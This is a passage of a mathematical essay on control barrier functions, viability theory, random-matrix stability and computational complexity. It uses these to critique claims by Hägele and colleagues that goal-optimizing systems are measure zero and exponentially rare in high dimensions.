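where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The state may approach the edge, but only at a speed that drops to zero as it gets there. Any controller that satisfies the inequality and doesn't change too abruptly with the state keeps the system safe. If an error pushes the state slightly outside, the same inequality drives it back. An earlier version required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. That would stop the car from ever using up any of its margin.

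For the car, a suitable h is the distance left after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). With α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes

u ≥ b(1 − kh/v)

At 8 m/s and 10 m from the wall, h is 3.6 m. With k = 1 per second the driver must brake at 2.75 m/s² or harder, while with k = 3 the driver may accelerate. A smaller k therefore restricts the driver more but makes the approach gentler. At 12 m/s and the same distance, h is −4.4 m, and satisfying the inequality with k = 1 would require braking at 6.8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

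Ames and colleagues give a general method for finding h. The engineer picks a fallback maneuver, such as full braking, and sets h to the smallest margin that would occur if the maneuver began now. The resulting safe set depends on how good the fallback is. If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the highest speed it can certify at 10 m falls from 10 to 7.1 m/s, although the car can brake harder. The distance d would not work as h because its rate of change, −v, doesn't depend on the braking. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers the high-order versions that engineers use when an action affects the limit only indirectly.

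In practice the barrier often serves as a filter, changing another controller's proposed action as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. If that controller pursues a goal, the goal can conflict with the barrier. For example, a cruise control set to 30 m/s must also stay two seconds behind the car in front, which limits it to 20 m/s when that car is 40 m ahead. Ames and colleagues resolve such conflicts by enforcing the safety condition strictly and letting the progress condition fail at a penalty. They tested this on a small wheeled robot that followed another robot along a lane.

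A system of this kind can get stuck behind an obstacle that doesn't move. Suppose a robot at (6, 0) heads straight for the origin, and a round pillar of radius 1 stands at (3, 0). To get closer to the origin from (4, 0), the robot would have to move left, which would violate the safety condition. The filtered robot therefore creeps up to the pillar and gets no farther. If it started slightly off the line, it would slide around the pillar, but a dead end would trap it from many starting points.

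The robot could walk around the pillar, so the conflict comes from how progress is measured. If V were the remaining length of the shortest safe path, a step sideways would count as progress. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that when a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states, functions certifying both properties exist, though it notes that people sometimes see the two conditions as competing. Like the older converse theorems, these don't show how to find the functions.

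### Is survival a goal?

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an organism by its essential variables, which are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within bounds for it to live. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) build on this idea to argue that a living system can succeed or fail by its own standard, which comes from what it needs to keep existing. For example, a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient. A planet has no such standard, so it can't fail to follow its orbit. A coffee machine can break, but only by a standard that its designer or user supplies.

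If this is right, it answers part of the objection that an observer can fit a goal to almost any system. The limits come from the organism's own chemistry, and a biologist can measure them before watching what the organism does.

Their model is a simple cell with an amount c of self-reproducing catalyst and a concentration n of food:

dc/dt = −0.075c³ + 0.5nc² − c

With n fixed at 1.4, the cell settles at c = 7.57 if c starts above 1.76, and dies out if c starts below that. With n below about 1.09, it always dies out. A cell with c = 3 and n = 1 is alive but declining, and immediately raising n above about 1.12 would save it. Barandiaran and Egbert call such states precarious. If the food supply can rise only at a limited rate, there are also "terminal" states, in which the cell is still alive but can no longer be saved, like the car at 12 m/s.

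They then measure how much extra food each precarious state needs, and let the cell swim. Swimming counts as following the cell's norm if it tends to supply that food. This allows for degrees of success, whereas a viability boundary alone only distinguishes life from death. In later work, Barandiaran distinguishes between actions that help too slowly, actions that don't help, and actions that have no effect.

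Drawing on Wittgenstein, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that dispositions explain some living processes better than norms do, and that attributing norms to agents outside a society is deeply paradoxical. On their view, a bacterium tends to swim toward sugar in certain conditions, much as salt tends to dissolve in water, and calling one outcome a failure adds nothing to the explanation. This objection challenges the step from "the cell will die unless n rises" to "the cell ought to find food", but it doesn't affect the mathematics of viability.

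A more basic difficulty is that staying within limits can be too easy to count as optimization. A stone lasts for centuries, and the frictionless rotation dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x never leaves a disk around the origin if it starts inside, although no continuous function steadily decreases along its trajectories. Survival can be restated as minimizing a penalty that is zero within the limits and infinite outside, but then every surviving trajectory does equally well. Flint's definition also excludes pure survival, because it requires a target much smaller than the basin.

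A set is viable if some choice keeps the system inside it, and invariant if every choice does. The stone would survive whatever it did, so its survival is not evidence of steering. The cell in a precarious state dies unless it finds food, and most ways of swimming won't lead it to any. If such cells reliably recover from many different precarious states, and the set of well-fed states is small compared with the set of states they recover from, then they are reaching a target set in Flint's sense. Once a cell is well fed, its limits no longer favor one trajectory over another, so any further progress would have to be toward a goal beyond survival.

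## Are goal-reaching systems rare among high-dimensional systems?

Hägele and colleagues claim that optimizers of a fixed loss have measure zero, so a system picked at random has no chance of being one. This is true if an optimizer has to be an exact gradient flow, but false if the system only has to lower a loss until it gets close to the minimum. Neither answer determines how the rarity of goal-reaching systems changes with dimension, which depends heavily on how one picks systems at random.

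### Exact gradient flows

In a gradient flow dx/dt = f(x) = −∇L(x), the Jacobian is minus the Hessian of the loss L and is therefore symmetric:

∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of coordinates i and j

With d coordinates, this makes d(d − 1)/2 equations at each state, or 6 for d = 4 and 499,500 for d = 1,000. Conversely, a smooth field that satisfies all of them throughout a region without holes is the gradient flow of some loss.

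A linear system dx/dt = Ax is an exact gradient flow only if the matrix A is symmetric. If the entries of A are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that any off-diagonal entry A_ij equals its counterpart A_ji is zero. The measure-zero claim is therefore correct for exact gradient flows.

But the probability is already zero for d = 2 coordinates and is still zero for d = 1,000, so it can't support the paper's further claim that the difficulty gets worse as a model's state space expands. (With one coordinate, every continuous field is a gradient flow, because every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative.) The number of equations per state does grow with d, but quadratically, not exponentially.

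### Descent to a small region

Now suppose that the system only has to lower a given loss V until it gets close to the minimum. Let the target be the set where V is at most some small value c₀, and require V to fall wherever it is between c₀ and a larger value c:

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 whenever c₀ ≤ V(x) ≤ c

If this region is closed and bounded, the left side has a maximum there of −m, where m is positive. Let G be the steepest slope of V in the region. Any field that differs from the original by less than m/G at every state also lowers V throughout the region, so the fields that lower V form an open set. The set is also convex, since the average of two fields that lower V also lowers V.

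In all these systems, V falls at a rate of at least m, so every trajectory that starts in the region reaches the target within a time of (c − c₀)/m and stays there. An open set of systems therefore meets both the reaching and the descent definitions of an optimizer.

For this to work, the target must be a region, not a single point. The system dx/dt = −x + 0.01 comes to rest at 0.01, so V = ½x² rises from every starting state between 0 and 0.01. For V to fall everywhere except at its minimum, the field must be exactly zero at that minimum, which requires d equations to hold, one per dimension. Such fields are rare, but only because the target is a single point.

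The margin can also be small compared with the errors likely in high dimensions. Suppose a system follows dx/dt = −x, with a target of radius 0.1 around the origin. In any dimension, V = ½‖x‖² still decreases everywhere outside the target if the change to the field has length less than 0.1 at every point. But a constant error of 0.001 in every coordinate has length 0.001√d. Beyond 10,000 coordinates this exceeds 0.1, and the system comes to rest outside the target.

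### What "measure zero" means for a space of systems

No finite list of numbers can specify an arbitrary vector field, so the space of all vector fields is infinite-dimensional. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992), in *Prevalence*, explain why ordinary volume has no counterpart there. Suppose a measure, like volume, stays the same when a set is shifted, and some ball of radius r has finite measure. In infinitely many dimensions, this ball contains infinitely many separate balls of radius r/4. They all have the same measure and their total is finite, so each has measure zero. In the function spaces normally used, countably many such balls cover the space, so the entire space would have measure zero too.

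Hunt and colleagues therefore propose a different test. They call a set of systems "shy" if there is a single distribution of random changes for which the changed system has zero probability of being in the set, no matter which system the change is added to. *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) states a version in which the changes come from a finite-dimensional "probe space", where volume is well defined.

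Exact gradient flows are shy, which can be shown using a pure rotation g as the probe. If, for some field f, f + λg were a gradient flow for two different values of λ, the difference between the two flows' fields would also give a gradient flow. That difference is a multiple of g, so it is a rotation and returns the state to where it started, which no gradient flow does. For any f, then, at most one value of λ makes f + λg a gradient flow, and a random λ has zero probability of being that value.

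A shy set can't contain an open set, so the systems that lower V outside a small target are not shy. Therefore, at least for smooth systems in continuous time and targets with some width, it is wrong to say that optimizers in either of the two weaker senses have "measure zero".

However, a set that is not shy can still be rare. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, a point on a circle moves by the rule x → x + ω + ε sin x. For every ε between 0 and 1, the values of ω that produce an attracting cycle form an open set with members arbitrarily close to every possible value. Yet for small ε, a randomly chosen ω is very unlikely to be in the set.

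### How unlikely is a stable equilibrium?

Calculating a probability requires a rule for drawing systems at random. The simplest case is a single equilibrium. A small displacement y from the equilibrium changes at the rate dy/dt = Jy, where J is the Jacobian at the equilibrium, and decays to zero if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part.

Suppose J is symmetric, as in a gradient flow, and its entries are normally distributed around zero. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the probability that all d eigenvalues are negative. For large d it is, to leading order,

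exp(−0.2747d²)

where 0.2747 is (ln 3)/4. For d = 10 this is about one in a trillion, although the exponent also has sizable corrections proportional to d.

If the signs of the eigenvalues were independent coin tosses, the probability would be 2⁻ᵈ, which is much higher. *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (Dean and Majumdar, 2008) quotes exact values for small matrices. For d = 3 the probability is 0.025, while three coin tosses would give 0.125. The probability is lower because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other like electric charges on a line, and they normally spread out evenly on both sides of zero. Forcing them all to one side pushes every pair closer together, and the number of pairs grows like d².

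As the dimension d grows, random sampling soon stops finding such matrices. *Multicanonical sampling of rare events in random matrices* (2010) reports estimates from simple random sampling only up to d = 7, and up to d = 40 from a method that steers the sampling toward rare matrices.

The d² in the exponent comes from the way the matrix was drawn. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) drew a whole random loss and counted its critical points, the states where the slope is zero. To leading order, the share of them that are minima falls only like e⁻ᵈ. The curvatures of such a loss in different directions are correlated, so all the eigenvalues can shift together without being pushed closer to each other. Critical points at low values of the loss are especially likely to be minima.

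For a random equilibrium of a gradient flow with d = 100 coordinates, the two leading-order formulas give a probability of stability of about 10⁻⁴³ for the landscape and 10⁻¹¹⁹³ for the matrix. Because the probability depends so strongly on how the equilibrium is sampled, saying that stable equilibria are rare in high dimensions means little without the sampling rule.

### Damping against random interactions

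Neither calculation includes anything that favors stability. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied a model that does, in which each species would return to its equilibrium population if left alone, but also affects the others at random. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, write it as

dy/dt = −μy + Jy

The damping μ is the rate at which each species recovers by itself. The entries of J are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, and J need not be symmetric.

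For large d, the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius about s√d around zero, and the damping shifts the disc to the left by μ. The equilibrium is therefore almost certainly stable if μ is above s√d and almost certainly unstable if μ is below. With μ = 1 and s = 0.1, a community of 64 species is very likely to be stable, and one of 400 is very likely to be unstable.

This result also shows how little is needed to stabilize a large system, although ecologists have mostly discussed it as a reason to expect instability. Enough damping makes stability nearly certain where it was nearly impossible, and for the community of 400, any damping above 2 is enough. About d random effects act on each species, but they partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only like √d, while the damping always pulls in the same direction. A system with 10,000 times as many coordinates therefore needs only 100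 times as much damping.

The eigenvalue distribution in *What drives transient behaviour in complex systems?* (2017) implies that, in May's model, the distance to equilibrium falls from every state only if the damping μ is above √2·s√d, which is about 2.83 for the community of 400. With damping between 2 and 2.83, every trajectory still reaches equilibrium, but some first move away from it. So in this model, making the distance fall at every moment takes 41% more damping than making every trajectory reach equilibrium, in any large dimension. If progress may be measured by some other quadratic function, a damping above 2 is enough, because every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function.

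An exact gradient flow still has probability zero at any level of damping. Imposing symmetry on the interactions spreads the eigenvalues along the real line as far as 2s√d, so the system needs twice as much damping to be stable. Opposed interactions reduce the damping needed. If each species' effect on another is equal and opposite to the effect it receives, J only rotates the state, and any positive damping is enough in any dimension. This is the extreme case of a result by Allesina and Tang (2012), who found that stable predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large if the pairs are tightly coupled.

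### Many equilibria

May assumed that an equilibrium exists and looked only at its immediate neighborhood. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko extended the model to the whole state space:

dx/dt = −μx + f(x)

Here f is a smooth random field with a gradient part and a circulating part. Let s now be the typical size of its Jacobian entries, and let m = μ/(s√d), so that m = 1 is May's threshold.

For m above 1, the average number of equilibria approaches one as d grows. Below 1, it grows like e^(Σd), with

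Σ = ½(m² − 1) − ln m

At half the threshold damping, Σ is about 0.32, so a system with 100 coordinates has on the order of 10¹⁴ equilibria. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with dimension, but these are only places where a trajectory could stop or slow down, and enough damping removes the growth.

How many of these equilibria are stable depends on τ, the share of the random field's strength that comes from its gradient part. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, derived the growth rate of the average number of stable equilibria for m below 1:

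Σ_stable = Σ − (1 + τ)(1 − m)²/(2τ)

With m = 0.5 and d = 100 again, and ignoring factors that don't grow exponentially, the average number of stable equilibria is about 900 if the field is entirely a gradient (τ = 1). If half of the field's strength is circulating (τ = 0.5), the average is about 0.003, so nearly all such systems have none. The average falls below one at τ ≈ 0.65. Closer to the damping threshold, even a small circulating part eliminates the stable equilibria.

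Ben Arous and colleagues point out that these figures are averages over random systems, and that a few unusual systems with very many equilibria can dominate them. They also note that the derivation relies on an unproven conjecture about the eigenvalues of large random matrices.

A system without a stable equilibrium can still have an attractor, such as a cycle or a chaotic set. Far from the origin, the damping outweighs the random field, which has the same typical size everywhere, so trajectories return to a bounded region. The system therefore reaches its target from any starting state if the target is the entire region, but usually not if the target is a single state within it.

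An observer can also think a system has reached a goal when it is only moving slowly past an unstable equilibrium. At m = 0.5, a typical equilibrium is unstable in only about 20% of directions and stable in the rest, so a trajectory may approach it and stay nearby for a while before leaving. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that such equilibria could slow the dynamics for a long time.

With damping above the threshold, the system typically has one stable equilibrium, but its location is not chosen in advance. *Nonlinearity-generated Resilience in Large Complex Systems* (2020) notes that the origin is almost never an equilibrium of this model. Damping makes the system likely to settle somewhere, but it can settle at a goal chosen in advance only if the field is also close to zero there.

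### The dispute over measure zero

On the forum LessWrong, the user RobertM criticized the measure-zero claim soon after the paper came out. In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM calls the claim an attempt to define away the possibility of building superintelligence. For the detailed objection, RobertM quotes an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own language models. According to that answer, the systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero. Language models still write grammatical English because training is a directed search, not a random draw from all dynamical systems.

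Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was correct and was the point. He argued that nearly every property someone might want a dynamical system to have is measure zero, so nearly all of them take hard work to achieve. He expects models to act more like optimizers of their training goals as they improve. His interest is in what form the remaining failures will take, which was the paper's original question.

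RobertM's objection shows that a property can be extremely rare among all systems and still be common among trained ones. The matrix experiments are a small example, since steered sampling found matrices that random draws would almost never produce. But training's success at grammar doesn't show that it also produces systems that steadily pursue a goal.

Sohl-Dickstein's reply supports the modest conclusion that nobody should expect optimization to appear without some cause. It doesn't support the paper's further claim, by Hägele and colleagues, that we should not expect training models to be optimizers "to be easier than training other properties into their dynamics". If nearly all useful properties are measure zero, we can't use that fact to tell which of them are easier to train. In particular, we can't use it to tell whether a model will learn to pursue goals consistently before or after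 it learns to pursue the right goal.

Both sides also concede too much, because the claim about grammar is true only of perfect grammar. Normally, a model that samples its text gives every possible continuation some probability, so its passages aren't certain to be grammatical. But suppose passages of a given length only have to be grammatical more than 99% of the time. The success rate varies continuously with the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any model above 99% stays above it after a small enough change in those weights. The weight settings that qualify therefore form an open set, as do the systems that lower a loss until they are near its minimum. There are finitely many weights, so volume is well defined in this case, and a nonempty open set has positive volume.

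May's model better illustrates the work that Sohl-Dickstein has in mind. In that model, the work is to supply a systematic pull stronger than s√d, without which a random draw almost never succeeds. Whether training gives a language model a comparable pull is an empirical question that a measure-zero argument can't settle.

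## Where could exponential growth with dimension come from?

Hägele and colleagues also claim that the number of constraints often grows exponentially with dimension. Several related results show exponential growth, including in the number of states a test of progress has to cover, the memory needed to compute safe sets, and the time needed to find a global minimum. These results are the strongest support for the claim, though each depends on its own assumptions.

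### One inequality per state

Suppose that V measures progress and must decrease at every state in a region, which gives one inequality, dV/dt < 0, per state. A region contains infinitely many states in any dimension, so to get a count that grows with dimension, we have to group the states, for example into the cells of a grid. A grid with 10 cells along each axis divides a cube into 10⁴ cells in 4 dimensions and 10¹⁰ cells in 10 dimensions.

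If V falls in each cell with probability one half, independently of the other cells, it falls in all N cells with probability 2⁻ᴺ. In 4 dimensions that probability is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. In 10 dimensions the exponent is about 3 billion.

The result of this calculation depends on independence, which means that knowing the system's behavior in one cell doesn't help predict its behavior in the next. If the sign in one cell determined the signs in all the others, the probability would be one half in any dimension.

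In most systems of interest, behavior changes gradually from state to state, so neighboring cells tend to agree, but this alone doesn't stop the exponential growth. Take a cube with sides of length 1, and suppose that dV/dt changes by at most K per unit of distance. An engineer measures dV/dt at a number of points and gets −m every time. Each measurement guarantees that V falls within a distance m/K of that point, but not farther away. To guarantee that V falls throughout the cube, the engineer needs enough points for balls of radius m/K around them to cover it. If m/K is 0.1, comparing volumes shows that this takes at least 2,000 points in 4 dimensions and at least 3.9 billion in 10.

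Choosing the points more cleverly can't get below these numbers, because V could still be rising in a gap between the balls. Approximation researchers call a function a "fooling function" if the samples miss what it does in such gaps. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains how to construct one that is zero at every sampled point but large over most of the region. It also shows that this exponential growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, persists for a standard class of infinitely smooth functions.

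So one version of the exponential claim is true. If the engineer knows only how fast dV/dt can change, the number of measurements needed to establish steady progress grows exponentially with dimension.

But the coin-toss version fails for any high-dimensional system whose rule fits in a computer. Rules that take B bits to write down can produce at most 2ᴮ different patterns of rising and falling, so at most B cells can behave like independent fair coins. For a neural network of fixed design with a trillion 16-bit weights, B is 1.6 × 10¹³. In 14 or more dimensions, a grid with 10 cells per axis has more cells than that.

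### The number of conditions and the odds

The probability of meeting every condition can shrink exponentially with dimension even if the number of conditions grows only linearly. If each dimension adds one independent condition that holds half the time, all d conditions hold with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is about one in a million for d = 20 and one in 10³⁰ for d = 100. Evidence that goal-reaching systems become exponentially rarer as dimension grows would therefore be compatible with linear growth in the number of constraints.

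Nor do exponentially many conditions require small odds, even if they are independent. Suppose that dV/dt in each cell is normally distributed around −μ instead of zero, with standard deviation σ. In 4 or more dimensions, V falls in all 10ᵈ cells with a probability above 90% if

μ = 2.15·√d·σ

The required pull μ is 6.8 standard deviations in 10 dimensions and 21.5 in 100 dimensions. The number of conditions grows by a factor of 10⁹⁰ between the two, but the required pull grows by a factor of only 3.2. That increase is enough because the chance of a failure in any one cell shrinks extremely fast as the pull increases. A distribution that produces extreme values more often would need a stronger pull. The required pull grows like √d, as the required damping did in May's model, but for a different reason.

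### Computing on a grid

The time needed to compute a viability kernel grows with the number of cells. A typical algorithm starts with every grid point inside the limits, deletes each point from which no action leads to a remaining point, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to delete. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives a computing time of 438 seconds for a problem about marine protected areas with three state variables and 100 points per axis. At the same resolution and speed per point, a problem with six variables would take 14 years and one with ten would take 1.4 billion years.

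The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains how to find the states from which a controller can reach a target at the end of a given period, whatever a disturbance does. The calculation starts with a function that is negative inside the target and positive outside, such as the signed distance to the target's edge. Solving a differential equation backward in time then gives, for each starting state, the value this function will have at the end of the period if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. The controller can reach the target from any state where this value is zero or less.

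The method handles general nonlinear systems and sets of any shape, but standard solvers store one value for every grid point:

| State variables | Grid points at 100 per axis | Memory at 8 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

The computation grows exponentially only with the number of continuous state variables. For systems that also switch between discrete modes, such as the gears of a car, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) shows that the computation grows linearly with the length of the period and quadratically with the number of modes.

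Better computers help grid methods very little. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) calls them impractical above three or four dimensions, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the limit at roughly five or six. At 100 points per axis, adding two dimensions requires 10,000 times as much memory.

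This exponential growth comes from storing a separate answer for every state, even when the full answer has a short description. Five cars that each brake toward their own wall have ten state variables between them, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁰ points, but five braking-distance inequalities, one for each car, describe the viability kernel exactly. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) avoids the grid by using random samples. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the dimension, but its answers are approximate. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates ranges guaranteed to contain every state a vehicle could reach under a given plan. This takes only about twice as much computation as simulating one trajectory, but the ranges can be wider than necessary.

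### Deciding whether a system is stable

Exponential growth may come from the problem itself, in which case a better method would not avoid it. Call a system stable if every trajectory converges to the origin and those that start near the origin stay near it. For linear flows, an algorithm can decide stability in time polynomial in the number of coordinates. Ahmadi (2011) proved in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* that the problem is NP-hard for flows whose equations contain only cubic terms. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide stability for all such flows in polynomial time.

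Ahmadi's proof converts a logic puzzle into a loss. Given a list of clauses with three entries each, the puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that exactly one entry in each clause is true. For each variable x, the loss contains the term x²(1 − x)², which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. For each clause, it contains a squared term that, at these values, is zero only if exactly one entry is true. The loss therefore reaches zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Ahmadi then uses one extra variable to make every term fourth-degree. Gradient flow on the resulting function is stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

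The hard cases are therefore exact gradient flows. It is obvious from their equations that the loss never rises along any trajectory, but deciding whether the trajectories reach the goal at the origin or stop somewhere else is NP-hard.

Ahmadi asked whether any algorithm could decide stability for cubic flows, however slowly. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that none can in any sufficiently large dimension. Shortly before, Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, had proved a similar result for a weaker property, which requires only that trajectories starting near the origin stay near it. In the main proof, Korda builds a simple computer into the vector field so that the origin has this property if and only if the computer's program eventually halts, which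 no algorithm can determine for every program. The weaker property is already undecidable in five dimensions.

In Shevchenko and colleagues' class of flows, the dimension is fixed and only the coefficients of the equations vary, so the difficulty doesn't come from growing dimension. Every stable flow in the class has a Lyapunov function of a particular algebraic form, which a systematic search will eventually find. If a formula gave an upper limit on the size of this function, a search that reached the limit without finding one would prove the flow unstable. Since stability is undecidable for this class, no such formula exists, and any exponential limit is too small for some stable flow.

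Difficulties can arise even in two dimensions. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, constructed a stable cubic flow in the plane that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. A search through polynomials would never succeed, although a short formula with an exponential in it works:

V = (x² + y²)·exp(−10xy/(x² + y²))

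Stability is also undecidable for some simple discrete maps, such as those that multiply the state by a matrix at each step and then limit every coordinate to between −1 and 1. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, credits this result to Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis. They also proved that stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise-linear maps in three dimensions, and an earlier result showed the same for maps with jumps in two dimensions.

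Löfberg extended these results to model predictive control, in which a controller chooses each action by minimizing a predicted cost. Although the controller optimizes at every step, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will bring the system to the target, even when the system is limited to three state variables and six control inputs.

All of these are worst-case results. They rule out a fast method, or any method, that works for every system in a class, but a particular system may still be easy to check.

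### Finding a global minimum

Suppose an algorithm has to find a state whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. It knows only that the loss is smooth, and it learns more by querying one point at a time. Each query returns the loss and all its derivatives at that point. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, cite a theorem by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin that the number of queries in the worst case grows at least as fast as

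(1/ε)^(d/p)

where d is the dimension and the first p derivatives can't change faster than a fixed rate. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10, and ignoring constant factors, this is 10²⁰ queries for p = 1 and 10¹⁰ for p = 2. Extra smoothness lowers the exponent, but the growth with d is still exponential.

*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar bound by packing small balls into a large one. The number that fit grows exponentially with dimension. If the loss has a dip in one small ball and is constant in the others, a query in the wrong ball rules out only that ball, so the algorithm may have to try a large share of them. The proof doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because it counts queries rather than computing time. But it relies on the same independence as the coin-toss argument, since the loss in one ball gives no information about the loss in another.

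*Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) restates a theorem that, for many classes of functions, finding a global minimum is practically as hard as approximating the function everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply to finding a point where the function is nearly flat, which gradient descent can do in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the dimension.

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for any smooth loss. If a designer knows the minimum is at x*, the system dx/dt = −(x − x*) converges to it from every starting state without any search. Exponential growth is thus unavoidable for an optimizer that has to find the global minimum of an arbitrary, unfamiliar loss, but not for one built to reach a known target. A system can also pursue a goal steadily without finding the best possible outcome.

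### Four separate costs

In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues infer from the number of constraints on monotonic progress that AI systems won't act as coherent optimizers "without considerable effort". They conflate four kinds of difficulty that can grow at very different rates.

Whether a goal-reaching system exists is usually the easiest question to settle. The system dx/dt = −(x − x*) is an example in every dimension, and it needs only one simple equation per coordinate.

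At a fixed resolution, the number of conditions that define such systems grows exponentially with dimension if dV/dt can vary freely from one region to the next. If the behavior in different regions is linked, far fewer conditions may be enough.

Verifying on a grid that a system reaches its goal can take memory exponential in the dimension, and for some classes of systems no algorithm can always verify this. But an engineer may tune a controller by trial and error and run it successfully for years without being able to prove that it is stable. Checking a solution can also be easier than finding it. If a loss can't go below zero, one evaluation confirms that a state with zero loss is a global minimum, even if finding that state took 10²⁰ queries.

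The conclusion about effort depends on how much training it takes to find a goal-reaching system, and this can also grow exponentially with dimension. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order ε^(−q/r) on the number of evaluations needed to approximate a function of q variables to within ε, where r measures the function's smoothness. For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, this is about 10⁵ evaluations with 10 variables and 10⁵⁰ with 100. If steady pursuit of a goal required a network to learn an arbitrary smooth function of 100 variables, no realistic amount of training would be enough.

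But the same bound applies to learning an arbitrary smooth function of the pixels in a photograph, and networks learn to recognize faces from far fewer examples than the bound would require. They can do this because face recognition has structure that an arbitrary function lacks. An exponential bound on training therefore applies to goal pursuit only if the behavior to be learned lacks such structure.

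## What structure keeps the difficulty from growing exponentially?

The exponential counts come mostly from systems where knowing the behavior at one state barely helps predict the behavior at others. In many systems it helps a lot, and the work of making progress, or of proving it, then grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates d, and sometimes doesn't depend on d at all.

### Linear systems

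In a linear flow dx/dt = Ax, the velocities at d independent states fix the velocity at every other state. If the flow is stable, it has a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries. That makes 55 unknowns for d = 10 and 500,500 for d = 1,000. An engineer who wants V to fall at the rate ‖x‖² solves

AᵀP + PA = −I

where I is the identity matrix. These are d(d + 1)/2 linear equations, and standard methods solve them in a number of operations of order d³. The flow is stable if and only if the equations have a solution P whose eigenvalues are all positive, so one calculation covers infinitely many states.

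Fewer numbers are enough if a larger value of one coordinate never pushes another coordinate down. Control theorists call such a linear system positive. Stocks of goods and populations often behave this way. Rantzer (2012), in *Distributed Control of Positive Systems*, builds on the fact that a positive system is stable if and only if some list of d positive numbers ξ satisfies d inequalities, one for each coordinate of

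Aξ < 0

One of Rantzer's examples is a network of four buffers, such as warehouses, that pass goods to each other. With one choice of transfer rates, their contents obey

dx₁/dt = −3x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + x₃
dx₃/dt = 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + x₄
dx₄/dt = 2x₃ − 5x₄

The list ξ = (3, 6, 10, 5) works because putting it into the right-hand sides gives −3, −2, −13 and −5, which are all negative. The largest of the ratios x₁/3, x₂/6, x₃/10 and x₄/5 is then a Lyapunov function. Suppose x₂/6 is the largest ratio and equals r. Then x₃ is at most 10r, so x₂ changes at a rate of at most −12r + 10r = −2r.

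This function has four unknowns, while a quadratic one would have ten. Each warehouse manager can also check one inequality using only the local transfer rates, so nobody needs a model of the whole network. *Scalable Control Design for K-positive Linear Systems* (2020) extends the method to linear systems whose trajectories stay inside some other cone of states, and the number of constraints still grows linearly.

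### Smooth losses

Suppose gradient descent runs on a smooth convex loss f with steps of 1/L times the gradient, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. If it starts at a distance r from a minimum, then after t steps

f(xₜ) − f* ≤ Lr²/(2t)

The dimension doesn't appear. With L = 1 and r = 10, the loss is within 0.01 of its lowest value after 5,000 steps, whether the state has two coordinates or two million. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that includes the time:

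Vₜ = t·(f(xₜ) − f*) + (L/2)·(distance to the minimum)²

On a convex loss this quantity never rises above its starting value of Lr²/2, so its first term can't exceed that value either, which gives the bound. Convexity matters because the tangent plane at any state never rises above the loss, so the slope at one state limits how low the loss can be anywhere else.

The bound applies only to the loss, so the distance to the minimum may still shrink very slowly. Also, r often grows with dimension. If each of d coordinates starts one unit from its best value, then r² = d, and the number of steps in the bound grows linearly with d.

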